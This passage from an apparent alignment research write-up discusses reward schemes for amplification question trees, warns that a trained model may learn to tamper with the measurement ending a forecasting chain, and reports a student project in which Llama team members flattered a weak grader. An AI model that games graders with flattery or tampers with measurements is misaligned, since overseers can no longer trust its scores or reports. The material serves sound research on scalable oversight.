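Developers could apply the same idea to the payment report by rewarding it for how well it predicts the verdict of an hour-long review. The review would in turn be rewarded for how well it predicts what happens when someone makes a payment fail with a test card and searches the log. Reviewers would have to start without having read the report, because a persuasive report could otherwise produce the verdict it predicts. Arun gives a similar warning about forecasts that influence events. Keeping the report from reviewers is hard in a question tree, where parent calls exist to read their subcalls' answers.

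The proposal also isn't meant to supply the reward for training another model. Arun expects the forecasts to become much less reliable when used this way, because the other model may learn to tamper with whatever measurement ends the chain. Approval training would have this problem if H used the forecasts to score answers. The method also needs a model that believes the developers will carry out the scoring as described. The post reports no experiments. The method looks most useful for questions that someone can eventually settle, which excludes many of the questions that amplification is for.

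### Paying each subcall for the difference it makes

Developers can also influence whose approval each subcall pursues by changing how they divide a shared score. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* describes a small student project at Stanford that compared three ways of dividing the score. Teams of three Llama-3.1-8B models discussed programming problems and wrote code. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the discussion and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1 without seeing the tests.

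Under the joint rule, every member received the team's score. Under the individual rule, the weak model graded each member's contribution separately. Under the counterfactual rule, member i received

S − Sᵢ′,

where S is the team's score and Sᵢ′ is the score after replacing only that member's contribution with a new sample. The last column of the table shows how far the weak model's average score exceeded the share of problems actually solved, with standard errors over five runs.

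| How members receive credit | Problems solved | Weak model's score | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no team | 42% | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint score | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 48% | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 60% | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Grading team members individually worked no better than giving the team a joint score. Giving each copy its own score may remove its reason to protect the others, but in this case each member could still impress the same weak grader, which often praised the team's discussion and peer review even when the code failed every test.

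The result for counterfactual credit is promising but hard to explain. Suppose that one remark about having reviewed the code raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, and further remarks add nothing. If all three members make the remark, none of them earns credit for it, because replacing any one member's contribution leaves the score at 0.8. If only one member makes it, that member earns 0.3. The rule therefore discourages redundant flattery but still rewards a member who is the only one to flatter.

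The method might also have reduced the excess score by training the models less strongly. Park multiplied each update by the member's credit, which is a difference between two scores and is often small. But the models did learn: the share of training problems they solved rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 15 under the joint rule. The project tested only one pair of models on one kind of task, with 50 held-out problems, and larger experiments might give a different ranking.

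Computing counterfactual credit in a question tree would take a lot of computation. In the 111-call example, developers would have to replace each answer in turn and rerun every call above it, which takes 321 extra calls and 111 extra scores for a single question. The credit would also still depend on what H prefers. Suppose replacing the false payment report with an accurate one changes the root answer from "no leak" to "line 9 logs card numbers". The false report gets no credit if H scores both answers equally, but if H scores "no leak" higher, it gets the difference as credit.
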